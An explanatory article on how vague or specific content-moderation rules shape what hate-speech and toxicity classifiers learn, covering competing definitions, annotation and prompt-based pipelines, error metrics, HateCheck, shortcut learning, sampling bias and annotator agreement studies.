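# How the specificity of content-moderation rules affects what classifiers learn

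## What makes a moderation rule specific, and how does it reach a classifier?

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and images may stay on an online service. On almost all major platforms, a classifier, a model that labels content "prohibited" or "allowed", now screens content first. Human moderators mostly review edge cases and appeals or label training data, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026). The classifier is meant to apply a rule, the written statement of what the service prohibits. The rule's definition is the part that describes the offence. A rule can be one line long or as long as a novella, and it can reach the classifier through examples that people have labelled, through a prompt that contains its text, or both. Most research on how a rule's wording affects classifiers concerns hate speech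 and "toxic" language in text.

### One post under three rules

Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) point out in *DefVerify* that the label for the phrase "white men are trash" depends on whether a historically dominant group can be a target of hate speech.

Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity. Its *How it Works* page defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably make someone leave the conversation. (The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but years of research rely on its scores.) The post is probably toxic by this definition, since it is disrespectful and some readers would leave. "Your essay is trash" is toxic for the same reason, since the definition doesn't require a comment to be about a group. The definition also doesn't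 specify whose departure matters, a white man's or a typical reader's.

In 2017 Davidson and colleagues published a dataset of about 24,800 tweets with a narrower definition of hate speech, which Khurana and colleagues reproduce in *DefVerify*. It covers language that expresses hatred towards "a targeted group" or is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult the group's members. This definition excludes the insult to the essay. It lists no groups, so each annotator still has to decide whether white men count as a targeted group.

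Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy covers direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, on the basis of ten protected characteristics, including race and sex, so on a plain reading it protects white men. Its second tier of severity lists insults about worthlessness and dirtiness, which include "trash", so a post calling white men trash is a violation unless an exception applies. A user may repeat the phrase to condemn it or report on it, if that intention is clear, and satire can be exempt too. Meta also allows some cursing at a gender in the context of a romantic break-up. That exception probably wouldn't cover this post even if it followed a break-up, since "trash" is an insult rather than a curse and the post attacks race as well as sex, but a moderator still has to consider it.

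A rule's specificity is the number of such case-deciding questions that it settles explicitly. An underspecified rule leaves some open, so several classifications are consistent with it. Specificity is separate from strictness. Two later datasets settle the question that Davidson and colleagues left open, but in opposite ways. The Dynamically Generated Hate Speech Dataset excludes men and white people as targets of hate speech, while the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus includes dominant groups. Both definitions are more specific than Davidson's on this point, but the post about white men can be hate speech only under the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus's definition.

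### The questions that decide cases

*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) draws on law and social science to list five questions that anyone defining hate speech should either answer or deliberately leave open. They concern the target groups, the status of dominant groups, the speaker, the type of reference to the group and the possible consequences. Platform policies also include exceptions, which the criteria cover only partly, in the question about the speaker.

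| Question | Perspective API | Davidson and colleagues | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups can be targets? | No group needed | Any "targeted group"; none listed | People with a listed characteristic; migrants and refugees against the worst attacks |
| Do dominant groups count? | Does not arise | Open | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Does the speaker matter? | Open | Open | Sometimes, as with self-referential slurs |
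| What ties the abuse to the group? | Nothing needed | Open | The attack must be "on the basis of" the characteristic |
| Which acts or consequences count? | Someone is likely to leave | Hatred, humiliation, insult, incitement to violence | Two tiers, from dehumanising comparisons to insults and calls for exclusion |
| Which exceptions hold? | None | Some uses of offensive words, such as quoted rap lyrics | Condemnation, reporting, satire, break-ups and others |

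The right list of groups depends on the classifier's purpose. A classifier that supports law enforcement would have to treat language as a protected characteristic in Belgium but not in the Netherlands. A list can also be closed, covering only the characteristics it names, or open to others. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which compares many definitions, includes one by de Gibert and colleagues with an open list of seven characteristics that ends with "or other characteristic".

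Khurana and colleagues let a rule's writer exclude dominant groups, treat them like any other group, or include them under stricter conditions, for instance by counting calls for violence against them but not discriminatory remarks. They set no default for the speaker, because a classifier often sees only the text. Knowing who the speaker is can matter a good deal, though. A person may reclaim a slur for their own group, and a technology executive who belittles female engineers can do more damage than an ordinary user who says the same thing.

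The criteria are firm only on the kind of reference. The text must contain a stereotype, a slur or a group characteristic, which can simply be the group's name. "They should lock you up!" is a threat, but it is not hate speech even if the person addressed belongs to a protected group, because the words don't connect the threat with the group. Adding a slur at the end would make it hate speech. For consequences, incitement to violence or hatred is standard, while incitement to discrimination and insults to a group are optional. Severity still varies within each category, and Khurana and colleagues contrast "Throw tomatoes at them!" with "Gun them down!".

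*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) builds a definition from these parts for a dataset on sexual orientation. The definition leaves out dominant groups and disregards the speaker. A text meets it only if it contains a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur, and also insults sexual minorities or incites violence, hate or discrimination.

Few published definitions are that specific. Khurana and colleagues checked 20 English datasets. Eighteen specified their target groups, but only four explicitly limited them to non-dominant groups, 14 left the kind of reference unspecified, and none took the speaker into account. These counts involve judgement. Khurana and colleagues put de Gibert's dataset among the two without target groups, despite the seven characteristics that the *Modular Taxonomy* quotes, perhaps because they used the description of the annotation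 task where a dataset had one.

A rule may leave a question open on purpose. Researchers who want to learn which groups people regard as victims of hate speech may leave the list of groups blank, an approach known as descriptive annotation. A prescriptive approach, in which annotators follow fixed criteria, is better for training a classifier, but Khurana and colleagues found that many datasets built for training used definitions loose enough to allow unplanned disagreement. Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification*, agree that precision can reduce differences between annotators but argue against fixing the set of groups, because such limits are often specific to one culture and new targets emerge. The case for specificity is therefore stronger for some questions than for others.

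Platform policies are now far longer than the rules in any research dataset. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words for Bluesky, 9,412 for X, 10,643 for TikTok and 26,298 for Meta. These totals cover hate, nudity, self-harm and other harms. Enforcement details make up 21,288 of Meta's words. Bluesky's count is a less direct measure of its policy because the company does not publish its human moderators' rules. Majumdar and colleagues therefore wrote much of the 1,198 words of enforcement details themselves, with a language model's help, from the documentation of Hive, the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

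This version of the Bluesky policy has three layers, and its ban on intolerance shows what each adds. The label description prohibits "discrimination against protected groups". The community guidelines list the protected characteristics, such as race, religion and sex. The details add that harsh political criticism is acceptable until it becomes an attack on people's protected identity. Someone who has only the label description must guess which groups are protected and when criticism becomes an attack.

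### Two routes from rule to classifier

In the older method, policy specialists turn the rule into annotation guidelines, which annotators use to label example posts. A training algorithm then adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its outputs fit the labels. The classifier never receives the text of the rule. In the newer method, the rule goes directly into the prompt of a large language model. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *Policy-as-Prompt*, based on their work at Spotify.

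Labelling loses information at several points. Annotators read the same guidelines differently, and Khurana and colleagues cite earlier findings that identical retweets have different labels in one widely used Twitter dataset. Dataset builders usually keep the majority's label, often from only three annotators, and discard the disagreement. In *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022) object that even unanimity proves little, because three annotators who agree that cats are better than dogs have only shown that they share a preference.

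Sampling also limits what a classifier learns from a rule. Hate speech is rare in random samples, so researchers look for it where they expect it, for example by searching for slurs, and the resulting datasets contain mostly explicit abuse. Even a well-written clause about subtle stereotypes has little effect on a classifier if hardly any post in the sample falls under it. When the guidelines change, relabelling the old data is often impractical, so the training set ends up with labels from two versions of the rule. In favour of training on labelled examples, Palla and colleagues note that a large number of them smooths out individual mistakes.

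For the prompt route, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a compact formula. The prompt $q$ joins a task instruction $I$, the policy $P$ and the content $C$:

$$q = \operatorname{concat}(I;\ P;\ C)$$

The model then outputs a probability $p_\theta(y = 1 \mid q)$, where $y = 1$ means a violation and $\theta$ is the model's weights. To change the rule, a moderator edits $P$ and can leave $\theta$ unchanged. The method is attractive because nobody has to label a new dataset or retrain the model.

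The losses occur instead when someone converts the policy into a prompt. Neumann and colleagues worry about what this compression does to a text that specialists and moderators developed through deliberation and testing. Superficial choices in the prompt also affect the output. Palla and colleagues review studies in which bullet points, capital letters, white space or length changed a model's performance, and there is no dataset between the policy and the model to average out such effects. Teams typically check whether the prompt conveys the policy's intent by comparing the model's decisions with human labels or expert judgements, so they still face most of the difficulties of annotation.

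A model that receives a moderation prompt also receives other instructions. Models give priority to their developers' instructions over those of businesses and users. According to Neumann and colleagues, a platform that believes it is setting a hard rule is therefore adding one more instruction, which may conflict with the others. They also expect models to influence the rules, as communities reword their guidelines into whatever a model can apply.

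The weights $\theta$ also encode a notion of the offence from the model's earlier training. The *Modular Taxonomy* includes a definition attributed to Google's Gemini, under which hate speech attacks people for "things they can't control", with religion among the examples. A prompt with a different definition has to override the notion learned in training. In cases the prompt doesn't cover, the model may well apply that notion.

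A wrong label can have at least three causes: the wording of the rule, the sampling of the training data, and the concept a language model had already learned. Each needs a different fix. Better wording cannot supply missing examples, for instance, and a mistake that looks like a misreading of the prompt may have little to do with the prompt. Developers can also mix the routes by including labelled examples next to the policy in a prompt, or by training a language model further on labelled data.

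### Counting errors

Suppose that a service receives 1,000 posts, that 50 of them break its rule, and that a classifier flags 60.

| | Breaks the rule | Complies with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 true positives | 20 false positives |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 930 true negatives |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really break the rule, here 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier catches, here 40 out of 50, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

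$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.73$$

F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. For example, in the study by Majumdar and colleagues, Bluesky's moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 on a random sample of posts, which gives an F1 of 0.22. Accuracy would not reveal this kind of failure. In the table above, the classifier labels 97% of posts correctly, but one that flagged nothing would reach 95%. Many hate speech studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. In the example, the F1 for the "complies" class is 0.98, so the macro-F1 is 0.86.

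A false negative leaves abuse in place and a false positive removes inoffensive speech. Fortuna and colleagues argue that marginalised communities bear a disproportionate share of both harms. But which cell of the table a prediction falls into depends on the rule being applied. Flagging "white men are trash" is a true positive against labels from the Measuring Hate Speech Corpus but a false positive against the guidelines of the Dynamically Generated dataset.

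### HateCheck

A single score also doesn't show which posts a classifier gets wrong. If the test posts come from the same collection as the training posts, a classifier can even score well by using shortcuts, features that predict the label in that collection but aren't what the rule prohibits. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a suite of short test cases, to address this. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. From an initial list of 59 abilities that a good classifier might need, they kept 29 and wrote one test for each.

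Eighteen tests contain hateful cases, such as threats, slurs, dehumanising comparisons and hate with altered spelling. The other eleven contain non-hateful contrasts that share words with the hateful cases, such as "I love immigrants" as a contrast to "I hate immigrants". Two tests cover counter-speech, in which someone quotes or mentions a hateful statement to oppose it. Others cover reclaimed slurs, harmless profanity and negated hate such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die."

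Most cases come from templates like that one. Röttger and colleagues filled the slot with terms for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Each group appears in the same sentences, so the rest of the wording cannot explain a difference in a classifier's results between groups. The 460 templates produced 3,495 cases, and the researchers wrote another 406 individually. Five trained annotators then checked each case, and their agreement was very high (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). After the researchers removed doubtful cases and their templates, 3,728 cases remained, 69% of them hateful.

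To keep the test cases clear, Röttger and colleagues left out humour, because their interviewees and the literature did not agree on when a joke is hateful. They also left out everything that depends on a conversation's context. HateCheck therefore tests easy cases, and a good result on it is the least a classifier should achieve. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) later extended the approach to ten languages. It omitted the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents.

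HateCheck also has its own rule, which defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. The protected groups come from a closed list of characteristics, including age, disability, pregnancy and sexual orientation. "Artists are parasites to our society" is therefore non-hateful in HateCheck, because profession is not on the list. The same sentence plausibly counts as toxic under Perspective API's definition of toxicity, so a classifier that flags it may fail the test while following its own rule correctly. To account for this in *DefVerify*, Khurana and colleagues labeled the HateCheck cases with the aspects from the *Hate Speech Criteria*, so that researchers can adjust the correct answers to each dataset's definition. They also added cases about men and white people, since all seven of the original groups are non-dominant.

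## Why does a vague rule leave room for shortcuts?

Developers usually test a trained classifier on a random sample of the collected posts that they held out of training. Many different ways of labelling posts can pass this test, and the procedure does not favour the one that matches the written rule. A vague rule makes this problem worse because it makes the labels unreliable on the few posts where those ways of labelling disagree.

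### Many functions fit the same labels

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data. This is a property of the model and its data, whereas an underspecified rule leaves unclear what is prohibited. A pipeline can be underspecified even when the rule is clear about every post, since the data may contain too few posts on which the predictors disagree.

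If the pipeline chooses predictors only by their held-out score, its choice among the best-scoring ones is arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues showed this with models for images, medical scans, language and health records. They varied details such as the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. Held-out performance hardly changed, but the models differed on stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to probe a particular behaviour.

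D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, where the best predictor on the training data is wrong for the intended use. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training images, so a model that didn't use it would have scored worse. Retraining with another seed doesn't help, because every good predictor on those data has the same defect.

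*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore use shape, location or, because the moons were smaller, the number of white pixels, and any of the three would work on held-out images from the same source. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. People would sort the images by shape, but nothing in the training set favored shape over the other two features. The paper adds that larger datasets rarely solve the problem, because a systematic bias in how the data is collected persists as the dataset grows.

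### An invented example

Suppose a service collects 1,000 posts to train a classifier. In 100 of them, the author attacks a group with a negative word, as in "[group] are disgusting". Another 5 are counter-speech that denounces such attacks in the same words, as in "stop calling [group] disgusting". The remaining 895 do neither, and none combines a group's name with a negative word. The service wants to prohibit the attacks and allow everything else. The shortcut is to flag every post that contains both a group's name and a negative word.

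| Posts and labels | Accuracy of the intended rule | Accuracy of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 posts, correct labels | 100% | 99.5% |
| All 1,000 posts, 3 of the 5 denunciations marked "prohibited" | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Test set of half attacks and half denunciations, correct labels | 100% | 50% |

With correct labels, the shortcut is wrong about only five posts, and a developer might not notice these errors. A random test set of 200 of these posts contains one denunciation on average. About a third of such test sets contain none, and on those the two functions get identical scores.

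The second row shows what can happen if the annotation guidelines don't mention counter-speech. Annotators then have to decide for themselves whether repeating an insult to oppose it is prohibited, and their stereotypes may influence the decision. If they mark three denunciations as prohibited, the shortcut disagrees with the labels on two posts and the intended rule disagrees on three. The shortcut now scores better than the intended rule, because the pipeline only measures agreement with the labels.

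More generally, let $N$ be the number of posts, $d$ the number of denunciations and $q$ the share of denunciations that annotators mark as prohibited. The intended rule then disagrees with $qd$ labels and the shortcut with $(1-q)d$, so the intended rule's advantage in accuracy is

$$\frac{(1-2q)\,d}{N}$$

The wording of the guidelines mainly affects $q$, and the sampling determines $d$. When $q$ is zero and $d$ is small, the pipeline is underspecified because the intended rule beats the shortcut only slightly. When $q$ exceeds one half, the shortcut beats the intended rule, and more data of the same kind can't fix this. With 100,000 posts in the same proportions, the shortcut would win by 100 posts instead of one.

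The two causes also interact. If the service added 95 correctly labelled denunciations to the original set, the shortcut's accuracy would fall to 91%, a gap that would almost certainly affect training and show up in testing. If annotators labelled all 100 denunciations under the old guidelines and again marked 60% of them as prohibited, training on the additional posts would reinforce the shortcut.

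### Why training tends to find the shortcut

Even an advantage of half a percentage point pushes training somewhat towards the intended rule. But networks learn some patterns more readily than others. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the principle of least effort in linguistics, by which speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". With cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, a network tends to stop learning once a simple predictor works. What counts as simple depends on the network's design. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have used the location of the stars and moons.

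Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) later made "easy" more precise in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by separating a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They built artificial datasets with two hidden features, a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that predicted it less often but had a stronger signal. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and its signal was 64 times as strong, the networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. This bias was larger in deeper networks and small in linear models. An image classifier likewise relied more on the colour of a large circle than on the colour of a small square, even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

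The number of examples behind a feature matters too. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a standard approximation for very wide networks, in which the error that remains along each feature $i$ shrinks exponentially during training:

$$r_i(t) = r_i(0)\,e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

Here $t$ is the training time, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ a number that sets how fast the network learns the feature. Lim and colleagues prove for linear networks that $\lambda_i$ is larger for features shared by large clusters of training examples. If one feature's $\lambda$ is 20 times another's, by the time the error along the faster feature has fallen to 5%, 86% of the error along the slower one remains. In the invented example, 100 attacks support the link between the word pair and the label, and only five denunciations contradict it.

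Longer training doesn't necessarily correct the imbalance. Lim and colleagues found that features from large clusters also keep more influence after training ends. The network can fit the exceptions in its training set almost perfectly and still misclassify new ones. For example, a classifier could memorise the five denunciations it was trained on but flag a new one.

This result is compatible with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models have little bias, because they count only reliance beyond what the data justify. The linear network that Lim and colleagues analyse relies on the majority's feature because doing so is optimal for the training data. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) takes a related approach, linking early learning to the features that vary most in the raw data. In its test on coloured digits, colour was the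 shortcut and accounted for about 25% of all the variance.

These experiments used artificial data and images, so applying their results to moderation is an extrapolation. It is plausible, because a classifier can detect "disgusting" from a single word but has to relate several words to recognise a denunciation. Chen, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) give some direct evidence from text in *Incorporating Human Explanations for Robust Hate Speech Detection*. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to detect hate speech in tweets and reached an accuracy of 80.9%. Removing the most influential word from each tweet lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points. Many hateful jokes in the data were questions, and putting a question word such as "why" at the start of tweets lowered accuracy by 19 points. Inserting rare words typical of the opposite class lowered it by 38 points, although at least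 one of those words was itself mildly rude, so this figure may overstate the problem.

### Sampling creates shortcuts even under a perfect rule

Jigsaw's researchers found this problem in early toxicity classifiers, which gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause in the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's article discussion pages. Annotators had labelled the comments using essentially Perspective API's definition of toxicity. That definition gives no reason to call "I am a gay man" toxic.

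The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. For "homosexual" the figures were 0.8% and 0.2%, but "atheist" and "feminist" were about as common in toxic comments as elsewhere. About 9.6% of the comments in the held-out test set were toxic. If the training set had the same share, roughly 58% of the training comments that contained "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), six times the average. Dixon and colleagues point out that their networks could take context into account. However, the data contained too few harmless uses of "gay" for training to penalise a network that ignored context.

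To test this explanation, they added 4,620 presumably harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms. They chose the passages so that, at every length, comments with each term were toxic as often as comments overall. They matched by length because toxic comments also tended to be short. For comparison, they trained a control model with 4,620 random passages instead. Using template sentences, they measured the gap between the false positive rate for each identity term and the overall rate. The sum of these gaps fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose by 5% with the random ones. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The definition of toxicity was the same in all three conditions, so the improvement came from the choice of passages alone.

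Words other than identity terms are also affected. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used dataset of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had published in 2016. Waseem and Hovy had searched for terms likely to turn up abuse and found many sexist tweets about women who commentate on football. As a result, the words most strongly associated with abuse included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". In another Twitter dataset, closer to a random sample, the top words were slurs and swear words.

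Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive, so at least 325 of its 350 flags were wrong. This problem was not apparent from its score on held-out tweets from the original dataset, a macro-F1 of 80.5 out of 100. That score dropped to 74.7 when the researchers removed 25 topic words that had nothing to do with abuse. A single account had written 99% of the racist tweets in the dataset, so a classifier could also take the shortcut of recognising that person's style and favourite topics instead of racism.

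A better definition of sexism would not have prevented any of this. Annotators who label a sexist tweet about football correctly still contribute to the link between football and sexism if the sample contains hardly any other tweets about football.

The general effect of sampling is less certain. The same classifier scored only 53 to 62 on five other datasets, which Wiegand and colleagues attribute to biased data. But definitions of abuse also differ between datasets. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) lists ambiguous task definitions and the difficulties of data collection as separate obstacles, and a drop in the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

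Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, raise another objection. Wiegand and colleagues compared datasets from Wikipedia, Twitter and Facebook, so differences they attributed to sampling may reflect the platforms. Razo and Kübler drew both random and topic-based samples from the same collection and concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. Their results are still consistent with the earlier ones. In the Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was 66 with random samples and 52 with topic-based samples, though abuse was also rarer in the topic-based samples. In a second collection, made up of comments on news sites, the scores were 34 and 29. The objection weakens the comparison between datasets but not the test with 500 tweets about sport, because those tweets came from the same platform as the training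 data.

The problem with identity terms, at least, is not limited to one dataset. Zhang, Chen and Yang (2023), in *Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective*, searched nine hate speech datasets and found more than 80 neutral identity-related words that were strongly associated with the hateful label. They suggest that these associations may come from the text a language model first learned from, in which some groups appear far more often than others, and from the places where researchers collected their examples. One dataset, for instance, comes from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum whose users mention people of colour mostly in hateful contexts.

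### Irrelevant features and insufficient ones

In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of mistake. A spurious association links the label to an irrelevant feature, typically because of a third factor such as the search terms used to build the dataset. A classifier that links mentions of football to sexism makes this mistake. In false sufficiency, the feature is relevant, but the classifier treats it as enough for the label whatever the context. For example, the word "disgusting" often makes a post about a group abusive, but a classifier might label any post containing the word as abusive.

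Nejadgholi and colleagues' main example is negative emotion. "We should admit that in our society, they are oppressed" contains a negative word but attacks nobody. The researchers tested three publicly available classifiers on two types of cases from HateCheck, insults such as "[IDENTITY] are disgusting" and denunciations such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting". All three flagged most cases of both types across a wide range of decision thresholds. This is close to what the shortcut does in the last row of the invented example. Flagging denunciations can silence people who describe discrimination against their own group, because they need negative words to do so.

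The rule determines whether a feature is irrelevant or relevant but insufficient. Perspective API's definition of toxicity doesn't require a target group, so a link between "gay" and toxicity is a spurious association. HateCheck's definition of hate speech requires a protected group, so the name of a group is relevant evidence. Under that definition, a classifier that flags every mention of gay people wrongly treats the group's name as enough evidence on its own, an error called false sufficiency.

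The distinction matters for repairs. Developers can remove "football" from a classifier's vocabulary and lose little, but without "disgusting" the classifier would miss real attacks. It instead needs correctly labeled examples of such words in both prohibited and allowed posts. Annotators can see that an ordinary football tweet is harmless without a clause on sport, so $q$, the share of wrong labels, would be near zero for these tweets under almost any guidelines. But they may well disagree about quoted insults, reclaimed slurs or harsh criticism of a religion unless the rule covers them. Vague rules are therefore more likely to produce false sufficiency than links to plainly irrelevant words, while biased sampling readily produces both.

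### When the examples are in a prompt

A language model given a few labelled examples in its prompt faces the same ambiguity, which is often more severe because there are so few examples. Adding a written instruction to the prompt might resolve it. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested this on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*.

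In their experiments on toxicity, each prompt contained 16 comments labelled 1 or 0, and two features fitted the labels equally well. For example, every comment labelled 1 was toxic and mentioned Muslims, while every comment labelled 0 was non-toxic and mentioned Christians. The researchers then tested the model on comments where the features conflicted, such as harmless comments about Muslims and toxic comments about Christians, so every answer had to agree with one feature or the other.

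The table shows results for text-davinci-002, the version OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The gender figures also include comparisons by sexuality.

| Competing feature | Answers that match toxicity, no instruction | Answers that match toxicity, instruction to judge toxicity | Answers that match the group, instruction to identify the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 51% | 61% | 67% |
| Religion | 42% | 57% | 91% |
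| Gender | 46% | 58% | 77% |

Without an instruction, the model's answers followed toxicity about half the time and group the other half. With an explicit instruction to judge toxicity, more answers followed toxicity, but around 40% still followed group. The instruction had about as much effect as replacing half of the examples with ones that only toxicity could explain. It had almost no effect on the older version, davinci.

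In this design, any mistake about toxicity counts as agreement with the group, so a model that ignored groups but was bad at recognising toxicity would get a similar result. The 40% figure therefore doesn't show that the model based 40% of its answers on the group. The instruction was also rather vague. It listed some kinds of toxic comment, ended the list with "etc.", and didn't tell the model to disregard which group a comment mentioned. The higher figures in the last column fit the idea of availability, since a comment usually names a religion outright but may express toxicity indirectly.

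Si and colleagues conclude that instructions work less well against a strong prior preference, but their experiments with reviews support this only in part. When the examples didn't show whether to sort reviews by sentiment or by another feature, text-davinci-002 nearly always went by sentiment. Telling it to sort by source (films or restaurants) still raised the share of answers that matched the source from 8% to 99%, while telling it to sort by length raised the match only from 1% to 19%. An instruction could thus override a strong preference when the model easily recognised the other feature, but largely failed when it didn't.

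These models date from before 2023, and current ones follow instructions much better, so the percentages probably understate what a written rule can achieve today. But if every prohibited example in a moderation prompt mentions the same group, the examples still fit a ban on mentioning that group, however capable the model is. Including harmless posts about the group as permitted examples would rule out that interpretation.

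## How do people's stereotypes fill the gaps in a rule?

In the invented example, the shortcut outperformed the intended rule once annotators marked more than half of the denunciations as prohibited. How many they mark depends on the instructions for such posts in the guidelines, and on what annotators assume when the guidelines don't specify how to label them. Researchers have studied the effect of instructions by giving different ones to different annotators, and the effect of assumptions by comparing labels with stereotypes about the groups that the posts mention.

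### How much guidance changes the labels

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) tested whether showing people a definition makes them agree. They collected German tweets about the refugee crisis and asked 56 internet users to judge 20 of them. Twenty-five participants saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. All participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was.

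Agreement was very low in both groups, and the definition did not consistently raise it. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.18 and 0.29. The usual recommendation for content analysis is at least 0.80, or 0.66 when some uncertainty is acceptable. The definition also made little difference to which tweets participants considered hateful. The share of participants who called a tweet hate speech in one group correlated at 0.90 with the share in the other.

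Seeing a definition of hate speech changed people's views on which tweets to ban. Participants without a definition called 40% of the tweets hate speech but wanted to ban only 18%. Participants with the definition called 33% hate speech and wanted to ban 33%, and their answers to the two questions differed in fewer than 4% of cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants partly aligned their own opinion with the definition.

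Twitter's definition left participants to decide much about these tweets for themselves. It banned promoting violence against people, or directly attacking or threatening them, on the basis of ten characteristics such as national origin and religious affiliation. Refugee status was not on the list, so participants had to decide whether an attack on refugees was an attack on national origin. They also had to decide what counted as a direct attack. Ross and colleagues mention the statement "the refugees will live off our money", which generalises and may be unfair but is not clearly hate speech.

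Longer instructions can have a much larger effect. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) introduced the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* and tested it on 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset. They randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. One group judged whether they personally found each tweet hateful. The other two judged whether it met the criteria for hate speech, one with detailed guidelines and the other with a single sentence. That sentence was essentially HateCheck's definition, with "e.g., women" in place of the list of characteristics.

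| What annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa corrects the observed agreement $P_o$ for the agreement $P_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Agreement was 72.5%, but a kappa of 0.15 implies that chance alone would have produced about 68%, because annotators chose one label much more often than the other. The annotators with the one-sentence definition also disagreed about largely the same tweets as those who gave their personal view. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction fall back on their own opinions.

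The researchers picked only tweets on which Davidson's annotators had disagreed, so agreement on ordinary posts would be higher. This doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, since all three saw the same tweets. But a small difference between the prompts might affect it, because the one with the detailed guidelines also told annotators to disregard their feelings and the one with the short definition did not. High agreement also doesn't make the labels correct, as Fortuna and colleagues pointed out about unanimous annotators.

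### Asking about features or about violations

A service might try to reduce the role of judgement by asking annotators only for facts, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and having software apply the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that this produces different labels from asking people whether a comment breaks the rule.

The researchers wrote a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and guidelines for an online forum, each of which prohibited three features. The forum guidelines, for example, prohibited threats, obscene language, and negative comments about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion. One group of annotators, who did not see the rule, reported which features were present in each item, and the researchers counted a violation if an annotator reported any of the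 three. Another group read the rule, decided whether each item violated it and then gave their reasons. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 annotators judged each item in each condition.

In all four settings, the annotators who looked for features produced more violations, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for comments and clothing, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. Missing context doesn't explain the gap, because when the researchers told another group of annotators that the purpose was to judge whether comments were respectful, the share of comments with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%.

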